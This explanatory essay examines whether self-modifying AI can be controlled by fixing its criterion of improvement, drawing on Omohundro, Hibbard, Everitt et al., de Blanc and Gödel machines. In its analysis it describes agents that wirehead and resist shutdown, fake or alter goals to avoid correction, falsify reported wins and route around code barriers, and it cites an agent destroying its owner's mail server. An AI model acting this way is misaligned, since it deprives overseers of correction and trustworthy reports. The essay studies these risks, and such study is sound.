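# Controlling self-modifying AI systems through a fixed criterion of improvement

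## What would it mean to control a self-modifying system by fixing its criterion of improvement?

A self-modifying system is a computer system that changes its own code, parameters, tools or decision rule in ways that affect its later behaviour. Researchers call this self-improvement when the changes make the system better at its work, and recursive self-improvement when the improved version goes on to make the next improvement. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines. By the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO was rewriting its own problem-solving rules, though its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules (Ren, Chen et al., 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Present systems mostly consist of a large language model and the software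 around it (prompts, memory, tools, control logic), and self-modification can change either part.

EURISKO's user in effect supplied a criterion of improvement, the rule that determines whether a changed version of a system counts as better than the current one. One proposal for controlling self-modifying systems is to write down such a rule once and keep it fixed while everything else may change. People cannot follow every rewrite, but they may not need to if they understand the rule that every rewrite had to satisfy. Whether that is enough depends on what "fixed" and "control" mean, and each word can mean several different things.

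### The modification loop

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) splits a self-improving agent into a solver, which does the tasks, a proposer, which writes possible updates, and a gate, which accepts or rejects them. It helps to list the evaluator separately, meaning the tests, model or people that produce the score the gate uses. In each round, the current version proposes a new version of itself, called a candidate. The evaluator scores the candidate, and the gate compares that score with the current version's to decide whether to accept it. An accepted candidate replaces the current version and writes the next proposal. Otherwise, the current version stays and tries again.

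Suppose a coding agent rewrites its own program (the numbers here are invented). Its designers set aside 200 programming tasks, each with a test, and their criterion is that a rewrite is better if it passes more tests within one hour than the current version. The current version passes 120. It proposes a rewrite that reads the error message before retrying a task. This rewrite passes 126, so the gate accepts it. The new version then proposes a more thorough rewrite, which would pass 140 tests if it could run for eighty minutes. After one hour it has passed only 118, so the gate rejects it.

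Write pₜ for the version in use after t rounds, qₜ for the candidate that it proposes, and s for the score. The gate applies this rule:

pₜ₊₁ = qₜ if s(qₜ) > s(pₜ), and pₜ₊₁ = pₜ otherwise.

It follows that s(p₀) ≤ s(p₁) ≤ s(p₂) ≤ … for as long as the loop runs, however good or bad the proposer is. This is the most attractive feature of the proposal. But the guarantee covers only s, and it holds only if the evaluator measures s without error. The designers care about the true score, meaning how well a version serves the intended goal. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call this J in *The Self-Improvement Problem* and explain that a gate cannot simply compute it, because a gate has to halt with an answer, while J may depend on everything a program would ever do.

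A fixed criterion of improvement still allows very deep changes to a system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. One variant adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests first. Another changes the rule by which it picks training examples, so that corrected cases of missed tests appear more often. The most ambitious variant replaces the procedure that revises such rules, switching from a simple adjustment based on failure counts to a search over several candidate rules. All three keep the same task objective, acceptance criteria and resource budget.

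The customer-service paper *CARE* (2026) adopts a taxonomy that calls self-improvement "bounded" if updates are judged against fixed external criteria, and "open-ended" if the system can also modify the mechanisms that govern improvement. An agent that rewrites its own revision procedure but is still judged against external criteria fits neither category neatly, and such agents are the interesting case for the proposal.

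*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), by contrast, describes experiments that gave language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. In one mode, the models were told to improve but had to decide for themselves what "improvement" meant. Grok-4 did not settle on a stable configuration in that mode, though it did under instructions framed around freedom or happiness. One model's behaviour is weak evidence about how others would behave, but the inequality above cannot apply to a loop of this kind, because the loop has no agreed s.

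### Four things that "fixed" can mean

The designers of the coding agent might call its criterion fixed and mean only that its text has not changed since the first day. That text consists of the sentence about passing more tests within an hour, the 200 test files and the script that runs them. It can stay the same even when the agent has full permission to edit all of it and happens not to have done so. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for a self-modification tells the agent not to modify tests or the evaluation infrastructure. Those files may also be protected in other ways, but an instruction keeps the text constant only as long as the model follows it.

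The designers may take "fixed" to mean that the system cannot write to the criterion. They move the tests and the script to a separate machine on which the agent has no write access. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, calls for something similar, an outcome check that the improver cannot change. But a locked test can still give a different result for the same program. Suppose the operators replace the test machine with a faster one. The thorough rewrite that needed eighty minutes now finishes in fifty and passes 140 tests, so the gate accepts a program that it rejected last week. The wording of the criterion is the same, but "within one hour" now allows more computation.

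Using a language model as the evaluator makes such shifts of meaning easier. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a stricter judge may assign a higher risk to a system that has not changed, and that a judge adapted to the system's own outputs may become more permissive. The survey suggests saving old versions of the system and rescoring them with each version of the evaluator under identical conditions. This lets people notice when the meaning shifts, but does not prevent it from shifting.

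Even if the designers also hold the criterion's meaning constant, down to the hardware and software libraries, its match with the intended goal can change. When the agent passes 120 of 200 tests, most rewrites that raise its score will probably make it a better programmer in general. When it passes 195, the easiest way to gain a point may be a trick that works on only one of the five remaining tasks. Users' needs can also change. For example, they may start asking for code that handles passwords when none of the 200 tests covers security. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* makes the general point that fixed references may lose coverage as new kinds of failure appear.

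The criterion can also be mismatched from the start. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes agents that write a program, run it and revise it using records of its failures. The loop keeps a version only if it performs the task better, so the loop doesn't measure or reward the reliability of the program's runtime checks (the code that flags possible problems). Similarly, the coding agent could remove half of its error checks without lowering its score if none of the 200 tasks triggered them.

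An advocate of fixing the criterion therefore has to choose between keeping the text of the tests fixed and keeping the tests matched to what users need. After the users' needs have changed, the designers would have to add security tests to restore the match, and that changes the text. A promise never to change the tests is much weaker than a promise that they will keep measuring what people want, and keeping the first promise can mean breaking the second.

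### Three things that "controllable" can mean

A designer who calls the coding agent controllable may mean that people can predict what it will aim at. After five hundred rewrites, people may be unable to predict the program's internal structure, but they can still predict that it passes at least as many tests as the original. This is useful but guarantees less than it seems to, because two programs that both pass 150 tests may differ in everything the tests don't cover, including what they do when no test is running.

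The designer may instead mean that people can correct or stop the system. Pu and colleagues define human control as having practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system, and distinguish this from corrigibility, the system's cooperation with such correction. People don't need to predict a system to stop it. Someone with an off switch and a copy of every earlier version can halt the coding agent and restore last month's program without understanding either. Being able to predict a system isn't enough to stop it, since a system could pursue a well-known aim and have no off switch.

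How much of this power people keep depends on their role in the loop. *CARE* distinguishes between systems in which people review each update, systems that improve automatically under human oversight but leave deployment decisions to people, and closed loops that run without human intervention. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that reviewing each update will always be a meaningful check. He compares the reviewer to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it hard to challenge a superhuman system's assessment that its even more capable successor is safe.

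Control engineers use the word in a stricter sense, calling a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. In the textbook case, the state is a list of n numbers, x, which changes by the rule xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where u is the input and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the inputs can push the state in all n dimensions, either directly or through the system's own dynamics.

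A coding agent is not a linear system, and nobody needs to be able to steer it into every possible program. But the comparison shows that fixing the criterion makes the agent harder to steer, even though it makes the agent's aim easier to predict. The state here is the agent's program, and the inputs are whatever the designers can still set: the supply of tasks, the computing budget, the decision to roll back, and the criterion. By fixing the criterion, the designers give up what is probably the strongest of these inputs. If they later want a slower and more careful program, they can no longer get it by rewarding care.

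### The argument in six premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for the proposal comes out as a chain:

1. The system keeps the criterion that its designers gave it.
2. It accepts only changes that are improvements by that criterion.
3. Doing well by the criterion is what people want.
4. Neither the system nor anyone else tampers with the score.
5. What holds for one change holds for a long series of changes.
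6. A system governed in this way is controllable.

If all six hold, designers who wrote a rule once still control the system after any number of rewrites. Different senses of "fixed" matter at different points in the argument. Write protection helps prevent tampering, but it doesn't show that the tests measure what people want. For that, the criterion has to match the intended goal and, if there is a long series of changes, keep matching it throughout. Whether such a system is controllable also depends on the sense of "controllable", so a defender of the argument has to choose one.

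This chain of premises is a reconstruction. People have defended individual links, usually for their own purposes, and none of them should be credited with the whole argument. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial, bears on the premise about accepting only improvements. As Pu and colleagues summarise the design, the proof must show that the rewrite is useful under the machine's current utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, add that the proof must take into account all possible later self-modifications, which bears on the premise about long series. They also stress that every component of the machine can be changed. The design therefore gives the machine a reason to keep its criterion, because it would evaluate any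 replacement by the present one, but does not make the criterion unchangeable. Nor does a proof that a rewrite is useful under a utility function show that people want what the function measures.

Most builders of working systems have designed them so that the first premise holds. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lists several agents that rewrite their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ranks its versions by benchmark score, and observes that they all keep the evaluation criterion fixed outside the loop. This design doesn't commit the builders to any view about control. The paper considers it a weakness because it exposes the agents to saturated benchmarks, biased judges and reward hacking. The paper's own system lets the evaluators evolve, but it still uses a fixed ground-truth check, independent of the evaluators, to decide whether to promote a new one.

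The evidence on the gate is mixed. Moser and colleagues prove that, with bounded tests and a finite list of candidates, a search can find an improvement whenever the list contains one and never accept a candidate that isn't one. But the proof concerns the bounded score, and they also construct a case where that score rises every round while the true score falls. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* describes a more everyday problem. A gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score on a fixed validation set will sometimes accept a worse one, because samples are small and repeated use of the same data can cause overfitting.

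Pu and colleagues come close to rejecting the final premise. They keep the acceptance criteria fixed in their own example, but still treat human control as a separate requirement that needs its own evidence.

### How far present systems go

The argument matters more the closer self-modifying systems come to running without people. In late 2026 they have moved beyond theory but still depend on people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that present systems improve relative to objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a review published in October by the research organisation RAND, reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research and that several leading laboratories attribute most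 of their new code to it. The review found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Undisclosed ones could exist, since the laboratories do not report systematically on how much of the work they have automated.

A few weeks later, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised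 one of the conclusions in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders will find these findings hard to check because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

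OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The threshold concerns capability, and a model can meet it without running any improvement loop of its own, so the classification does not contradict RAND's finding. In a small trial as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did both without further help, but the resulting model was far weaker than the system itself. He thinks it is unclear whether any present system could design a significantly more capable successor alone.

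The most literal case of self-modification so far appears in a preprint of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). A model was given its own 27 billion weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace without training tools. It could test an edit up to twenty times before submitting or withdrawing it. In one protocol, the model submitted three edits across eight reported sessions, and the best raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so no edited model proposed the next edit, and the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication. Fan, Liu and their co-authors want a person to approve every model made this way.

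## Will the system keep the criterion it was given?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar agents keep their criterion because their builders put it outside the part of the system that the agents can rewrite. Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), doubted that such barriers would hold. He predicted that a powerful system would look for ways around a barrier protecting its code, perhaps by building a second system to do what it could not do itself. But he also gave a reason to expect that even after getting past the barrier, the system would leave its goal unchanged.

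### The argument for goal preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A goal-directed system picks the action that it expects to serve its goal best. Rewriting the goal is also an action, so the system judges it by its current goal. After the rewrite, the system would pursue the new goal and usually achieve less of the old one, so it rejects the rewrite. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

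The robot rejects the new goal by the same calculation that would make it reject a slower search algorithm, so it doesn't need any attachment to chess.

The argument requires a system with one clear goal. Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems will develop one, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, using fuel and gaining nothing. A system that examines itself has reason to remove such loops, and to write its goal out explicitly so that later versions can follow it. This step looks weaker than the rest of the argument, because the traveller has to give up one of the three preferences to break the loop, and the old preferences don't determine which. A system with inconsistent goals may therefore have to change them before it has a clear goal to preserve.

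### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned a version of the argument into a theorem. His agent acts and observes in turns, and h stands for the history of everything it has done and seen. A policy π is a rule that takes the history and returns two things: the next action a, and the policy π′ that the agent will use from then on. A policy that always returns itself never modifies the agent. The value of a policy is

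v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha),

where u is the utility function, γ is the discount factor, and the last term averages over the observations that might follow action a. The agent starts with the policy π*, which always returns the pair of action and successor policy with the highest expected value.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that π* always returns itself as its successor. He assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history another policy did strictly better than π*. Then it must do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. Both policies have the same history up to that point, so the other policy could do better only by returning a better pair of action and successor. This is impossible because π*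 already returns the best pair.

The same utility function, u, scores both sides of every comparison. Adopting a new utility function matters only because it changes the system's later actions, and u still evaluates those actions. This is a formal version of Omohundro's argument.

Hibbard argues that an agent that never changes its policy can still improve its beliefs. In his account, learning doesn't count as self-modification because the agent updates its beliefs from past observations, whereas it assesses a change of policy by using its current beliefs to predict the consequences.

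The proof depends heavily on the condition about strict improvement. Without it, the proof establishes only that some best policy leaves itself unchanged, and the agent might pick a different policy that it values equally. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of an agent that ignores how its modifications will change its behaviour. They therefore try to distinguish agents that keep their goals for a good reason from other agents.

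### Three ways to value the future

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what real systems can do. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). They measure performance by the original utility function, u₁, and assume that u₁ captures what the designers want.

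Before an agent in this model can value the future, it must settle which utility function scores the later steps and which policy it expects to choose the later actions. Here hₖ denotes the history up to and including step k, and t denotes the present step. Three agents settle these questions differently.

- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ). It scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
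- An ignorant agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ). It scores every step with its present utility function, and calculates as if its present policy would go on choosing the actions.
- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant one, but calculates with the policy that will really be choosing the actions after each modification.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, so that a constant reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that honest play earns 0.6 a step by the original function. After the switch the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another, and its play earns only 0.1. (The figures are invented.)

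| Agent | Value of switching | Value of not switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 1.5 | 6 | does not switch |

The hedonistic agent credits itself with 1 for every step after the switch, for a total of 10, against 0.6 × 10 = 6 for honest play. Theorem 14 shows more generally that always installing the function that scores everything as 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does. This is because no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the switch. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its perfect score, and that people may find it hard to stop.

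The ignorant agent values both options at 6, because it expects to go on playing as it does now, at 0.6 a step, whether or not it switches. Theorem 15 states that two policies have equal ignorant value if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in one modification. The modification doesn't affect the value because the utilities and beliefs do not depend on it and the formula takes all later actions from the present policy. The agent may then break the tie in favour of a change that ruins it. Hibbard's rule against changing without a strict gain would prevent the switch in this case, but not if the command came with a slightly better move, worth 0.61 instead of 0.6. The ignorant agent would then compare 6.01 with 6 and switch.

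Designers who assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world will typically build an ignorant agent. Giving the agent an accurate model of its own workings may not fix this, because it could still calculate with the ignorant formula.

The realistic agent can still play a good move during the step when it switches, which earns 0.6. After that it expects 0.1 a step, so switching is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5. Not switching is worth 6, so the agent refuses to switch. According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are exactly as good, as measured by u₁, as those the first policy would have chosen.

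The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step t chooses optimally but picks a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so handing over to the first policy instead would have had a strictly higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and so must each one after it.

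Everitt and colleagues concede that good performance by a realistic agent is "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. Their theorem is still stronger than Hibbard's, because it covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random.

The theorem allows the agent to change its code and even its utility function. A realistic agent may adopt a faster program that makes the same moves. It could also halve every number in its utility function, since this wouldn't change which action is best. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches by following its own policies, so a successor might have terrible plans for situations that never arise.

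All three chess agents start with the same utility function, so a designer who inspected only that function could not tell which of them would keep it.

### What the realistic agent has to know

Theorem 16 assumes that the first policy is optimal. An agent that only approximates the best action may accept a successor that is slightly worse as measured by u₁, and such losses could add up over many modifications.

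The agent must also know what each modification will do. Suppose the realistic chess agent finds an update that it expects to raise its play from 0.6 to 0.65 a step. It values the update at 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.45, compared with 6 for staying as it is. If the update actually installs the function that scores everything as 1, the true value is 1.5, and the agent has given up its goal because it calculated correctly from a false belief. Even an agent that suspected this would install the update if it put the chance of the bad outcome below one in eleven. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the assumption of known effects an important next step, because a real agent would have to learn what its modifications do. This seems to be the most demanding of the assumptions for a system that rewrites large amounts of code.

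A third assumption is that neither the utilities nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on how it modifies itself. Omohundro describes a utility function that violates the assumption about utilities by rewarding the system for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. A system with that goal would achieve it by overwriting the stored function. He calls this example obscure and says that probably no one would want to build such a system.

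The theorem covers the utility function but not its input, so a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. An agent that keeps its goal will also resist designers who try to correct a badly written u₁. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it has reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

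### When changing the goal serves the goal

The assumption about beliefs fails when other people or machines can see the utility function and react to it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a system may then replace its goal because doing so serves the old one. They think most such cases are likely to meet three conditions: the system expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

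Such a system may do better by changing its goal than by keeping it and copying the behaviour that the new goal would produce, because others may be responding to the goal itself. In one of their examples, a system promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Suppose the system gains 10 from her cooperation and loses 3 by giving the reward. Once she has cooperated, it has nothing to gain by keeping its promise, so Alice foresees that it will cheat and does not cooperate, and the system gets 0. If it visibly adds a heavy penalty for broken promises to its utility function, Alice can trust it, and it gets 7 by the standard of its old goal.

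Similar reasoning applies to threats, bargaining and blackmail. A system that would suffer badly from getting less than $80 out of $100 may get $80 from a partner who knows this, but two such systems bargaining with each other would both get nothing. Omohundro had allowed for such cases, noting that a system might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveal it to deter attackers. He adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up part of its goals to avoid destruction.

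These systems are realistic agents in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. They foresee the consequences of the change and judge them by their present utility function, and by that standard they should switch.

A series of changes that each seem sensible can leave a system working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine one system that values only paperclips and another that values only thumbtacks. To seal an alliance, both change their utility functions to give each product half the weight. They then meet a powerful third system that values thumbtacks, gives paperclips negative value and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose (with invented numbers) that war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while surrender would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war is worth 40 and surrender 50, so the first system surrenders and starts working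 against paperclips. By its original goal, war would have been worth 40 and surrender 0.

It could have prevented this by including in the first change a penalty for any later change that scored worse on the original goal. But the thumbtack system would then have had less reason to trust it, and it had made the first change to gain that trust.

How far this weakens the first premise depends on the system's surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect a system that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, because it would gain little from their good opinion. A system that could convincingly fake a change of goal would also serve its old goal better than one that really changed. In Miller and colleagues' opening story, a paperclip maker gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not turn it off. People might welcome that change, but the system would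 no longer have the criterion they wrote.

### The same words in a new model of the world

A system can lose its goal without editing it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. Its goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything definite. The agent has to translate the goal into the terms of the new model before it can make plans.

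De Blanc works through a much smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and its sensor detects only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a map from the new squares to the old ones, and a map back, that make each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The search found several imperfect solutions. The best of ten runs matched the two new end squares to the two old end squares and divided the new middle square almost equally between old squares 2 and 3. The agent gives each new square the utility of the old squares it matches.

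| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

For the right end, the result is what most people would expect. The last row applies the same map to the goal "stand in square 3". An agent that kept those words would go to the middle of the corridor, but the translated goal gives the middle square about half a point and sends the agent to square 4. In the old corridor, square 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor those are different squares, and nothing in the original utility function determines which was meant. Even a system with every reason to preserve its goal would have to choose between these two interpretations.

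Hibbard and Everitt and colleagues define utility functions over sequences of actions and observations. The form of these sequences stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes, so their theorems do not cover this problem. De Blanc considers a similar way to avoid the problem, defining the goal by what the agent perceives, but finds it unsatisfactory. Designers care about the world itself, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

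Hibbard offers a partial answer in the same paper as his proof. The designers write the utility function as a set of descriptions, which the agent matches to parts of the model it has learned. When the model changes, the agent can match them again. In his toy example, the environment has three hidden on-off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores 1 when its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed". Once it has learned a model with three variables, it can match this description to the third. The description would fit more than one variable if two were unobserved, and would fit nothing if all were observed. Hibbard accepts that an agent may then fail to find a unique match, or keep learning in case one appears.

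In the corridor, the description "the square where the sensor reports the right end" correctly identifies square 4 in the old model and square 5 in the new one. No such description identifies old square 3, because the sensor gave the same reading in squares 2 and 3. The method works best where designers can say in advance how to recognise what they care about. Hibbard thinks they often can in the physical world, and suggests using names, images and recordings to identify a particular person. But Proposition 4 does not protect the matching, because the matching changes through learning, which his proof treats separately from self-modification.

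### Present language-model agents

A language-model agent does not normally calculate any of the three sums. It produces its next action from its training and the text in front of it, so its behaviour can at most resemble that of one of the three types.

The whole loop around such an agent is easier to classify. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator judges each candidate's behaviour by the existing criterion, which is the realistic combination. The loop tests modifications instead of predicting their effects, so it avoids the assumption that misled the chess agent with the false update. But the test covers only behaviour during the test itself, whereas the realistic agent's sum covers the whole future. The loop also doesn't show that the model inside it would keep the benchmark if it could choose another.

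Grok-4 came closer to having that freedom when it rewrote its own system prompt. It did not settle on a stable configuration, but that does not make it hedonistic, because a hedonistic agent would move to an easier standard and stay there.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an accident that slightly resembles the ignorant type. An agent destroyed its own mail server while trying to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, and did not realise that its owner would lose access to the server too. The agent damaged one of its own tools without foreseeing the result, but it misjudged the effect on its owner. An ignorant agent may predict the outside world perfectly and overlook only the change in its own later decisions. The incident also did not involve the agent's criterion.

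An experimenter could tell the types apart by giving an agent write access to its criterion and offering it one that is easier to satisfy. A hedonistic agent would accept and a realistic one would decline, while an ignorant agent would choose without regard to how the change would affect its later work. The experimenter would have to avoid telling the agent not to edit its criterion, because the agent might then decline only to follow that instruction.

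## Can the system prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model keeps its goal only if it knows what each modification will do. Because a program is written in an exact language and runs on hardware that follows exact rules, a system could prove what a rewrite will do and accept it only if it can prove a benefit. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned this idea into a complete design, which he revised until 2006. The design is the strongest support for the second premise, that the system accepts only changes that are improvements by its criterion.

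### How the Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer that runs once, for T time steps. Its memory holds a program, p, with two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for a proof that some rewrite of p would be an improvement.

The criterion is a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present step t to the end:

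u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward received as input at step t. Designers can choose a different function, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average. The function also accounts for the resources used in computation, including the search for proofs.

Before the machine starts, the designers write a set of axioms into p:

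- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory.
- Reward axioms specify which inputs count as rewards and what each instruction or action costs.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can describe the world completely or only list the probability distributions that might govern it.
- Standard axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.
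- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, including p itself.
- Utility axioms define u.

A program can contain its own full description, just as a program can print its own source code.

The searcher tests small programs called proof techniques, whose outputs are proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it reads from the machine's memory, which keeps invalid steps out. The searcher gives each technique w a weight P(w), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase i, it runs every technique with a weight of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If the language has two instructions, a technique three instructions long has a weight of 1/8. It first runs in phase 3, for one step, and in phase 10 it can run for up to 128.

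A technique can also write a new program, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog. The searcher wants to prove the following "target theorem" about it:

u(state at t₁, with the switch on) > u(state at t₁, with the switch off).

If the switch is on, the machine runs switchprog at time t₁; otherwise it keeps running p. t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. Once a technique has proved a target theorem, a short routine checks that t₁ has not passed, turns the switch on, waits until then, and hands control to switchprog. The new program may then overwrite all of p, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

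### Why an accepted rewrite is the best one available

By Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1, a search that accepts the first improvement it finds does not lose the chance of a larger one. For any utility function that can be formalised, and any consistent set of axioms, running an accepted rewrite now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because the target theorem compares switching now with leaving p running. If p keeps running, the searcher does too, so the value of not switching already includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later.

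Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 a step, and its searcher needs ten more steps to find a rewrite that earns 5 a step. Waiting for that rewrite is worth 10 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 460. The searcher first reaches a candidate that earns 2 a step but deletes the searcher. This candidate is worth 200, less than waiting, so its target theorem is false. A version that keeps the searcher running at full speed is worth 10 × 2 + 90 × 5 = 470, so the machine would gain by switching to it.

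Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but the comparison covers only what this searcher could find from these axioms in the time left. There may be a much better program that the searcher would never reach. He also writes that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows the rewrite to be good for all later self-modifications that it affects. This looks slightly too strong, because the theorem compares totals, and a total can be higher even when one of the later rewrites is a mistake, if other gains outweigh the loss.

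Like the realistic agent, the machine uses its current utility function to evaluate any new one, and it needs the same kind of proof before it changes even the form of the target theorem.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which replaces ">" in the target theorem with "≥". This version rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. It could keep making changes that gain nothing, which Hibbard's requirement of strict improvement excluded.

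### Missed improvements and false axioms

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these may be target theorems, and the machine would ignore those rewrites even with unlimited time. Every proof-based gate has this defect. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but replies that people cannot do much either when no proof exists. This underrates what people do without proofs, since engineers regularly adopt improvements because they worked in tests. For control, however, a missed improvement only limits performance and doesn't let a bad change through.

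Proofs may also take too long to find. If a technique w can prove a theorem in a certain number of steps, the searcher needs at most that many steps multiplied by a constant proportional to 1/P(w). The value of 1/P(w) is 8 for the technique with three instructions, but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for one with 100 instructions, so the machine's lifetime may end before the searcher finds the proof.

Schmidhuber points out that a proof doesn't have to calculate either utility, only show which is higher, and that small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. He imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove quickly that setting off now is better than going hungry. It can then work out the route later.

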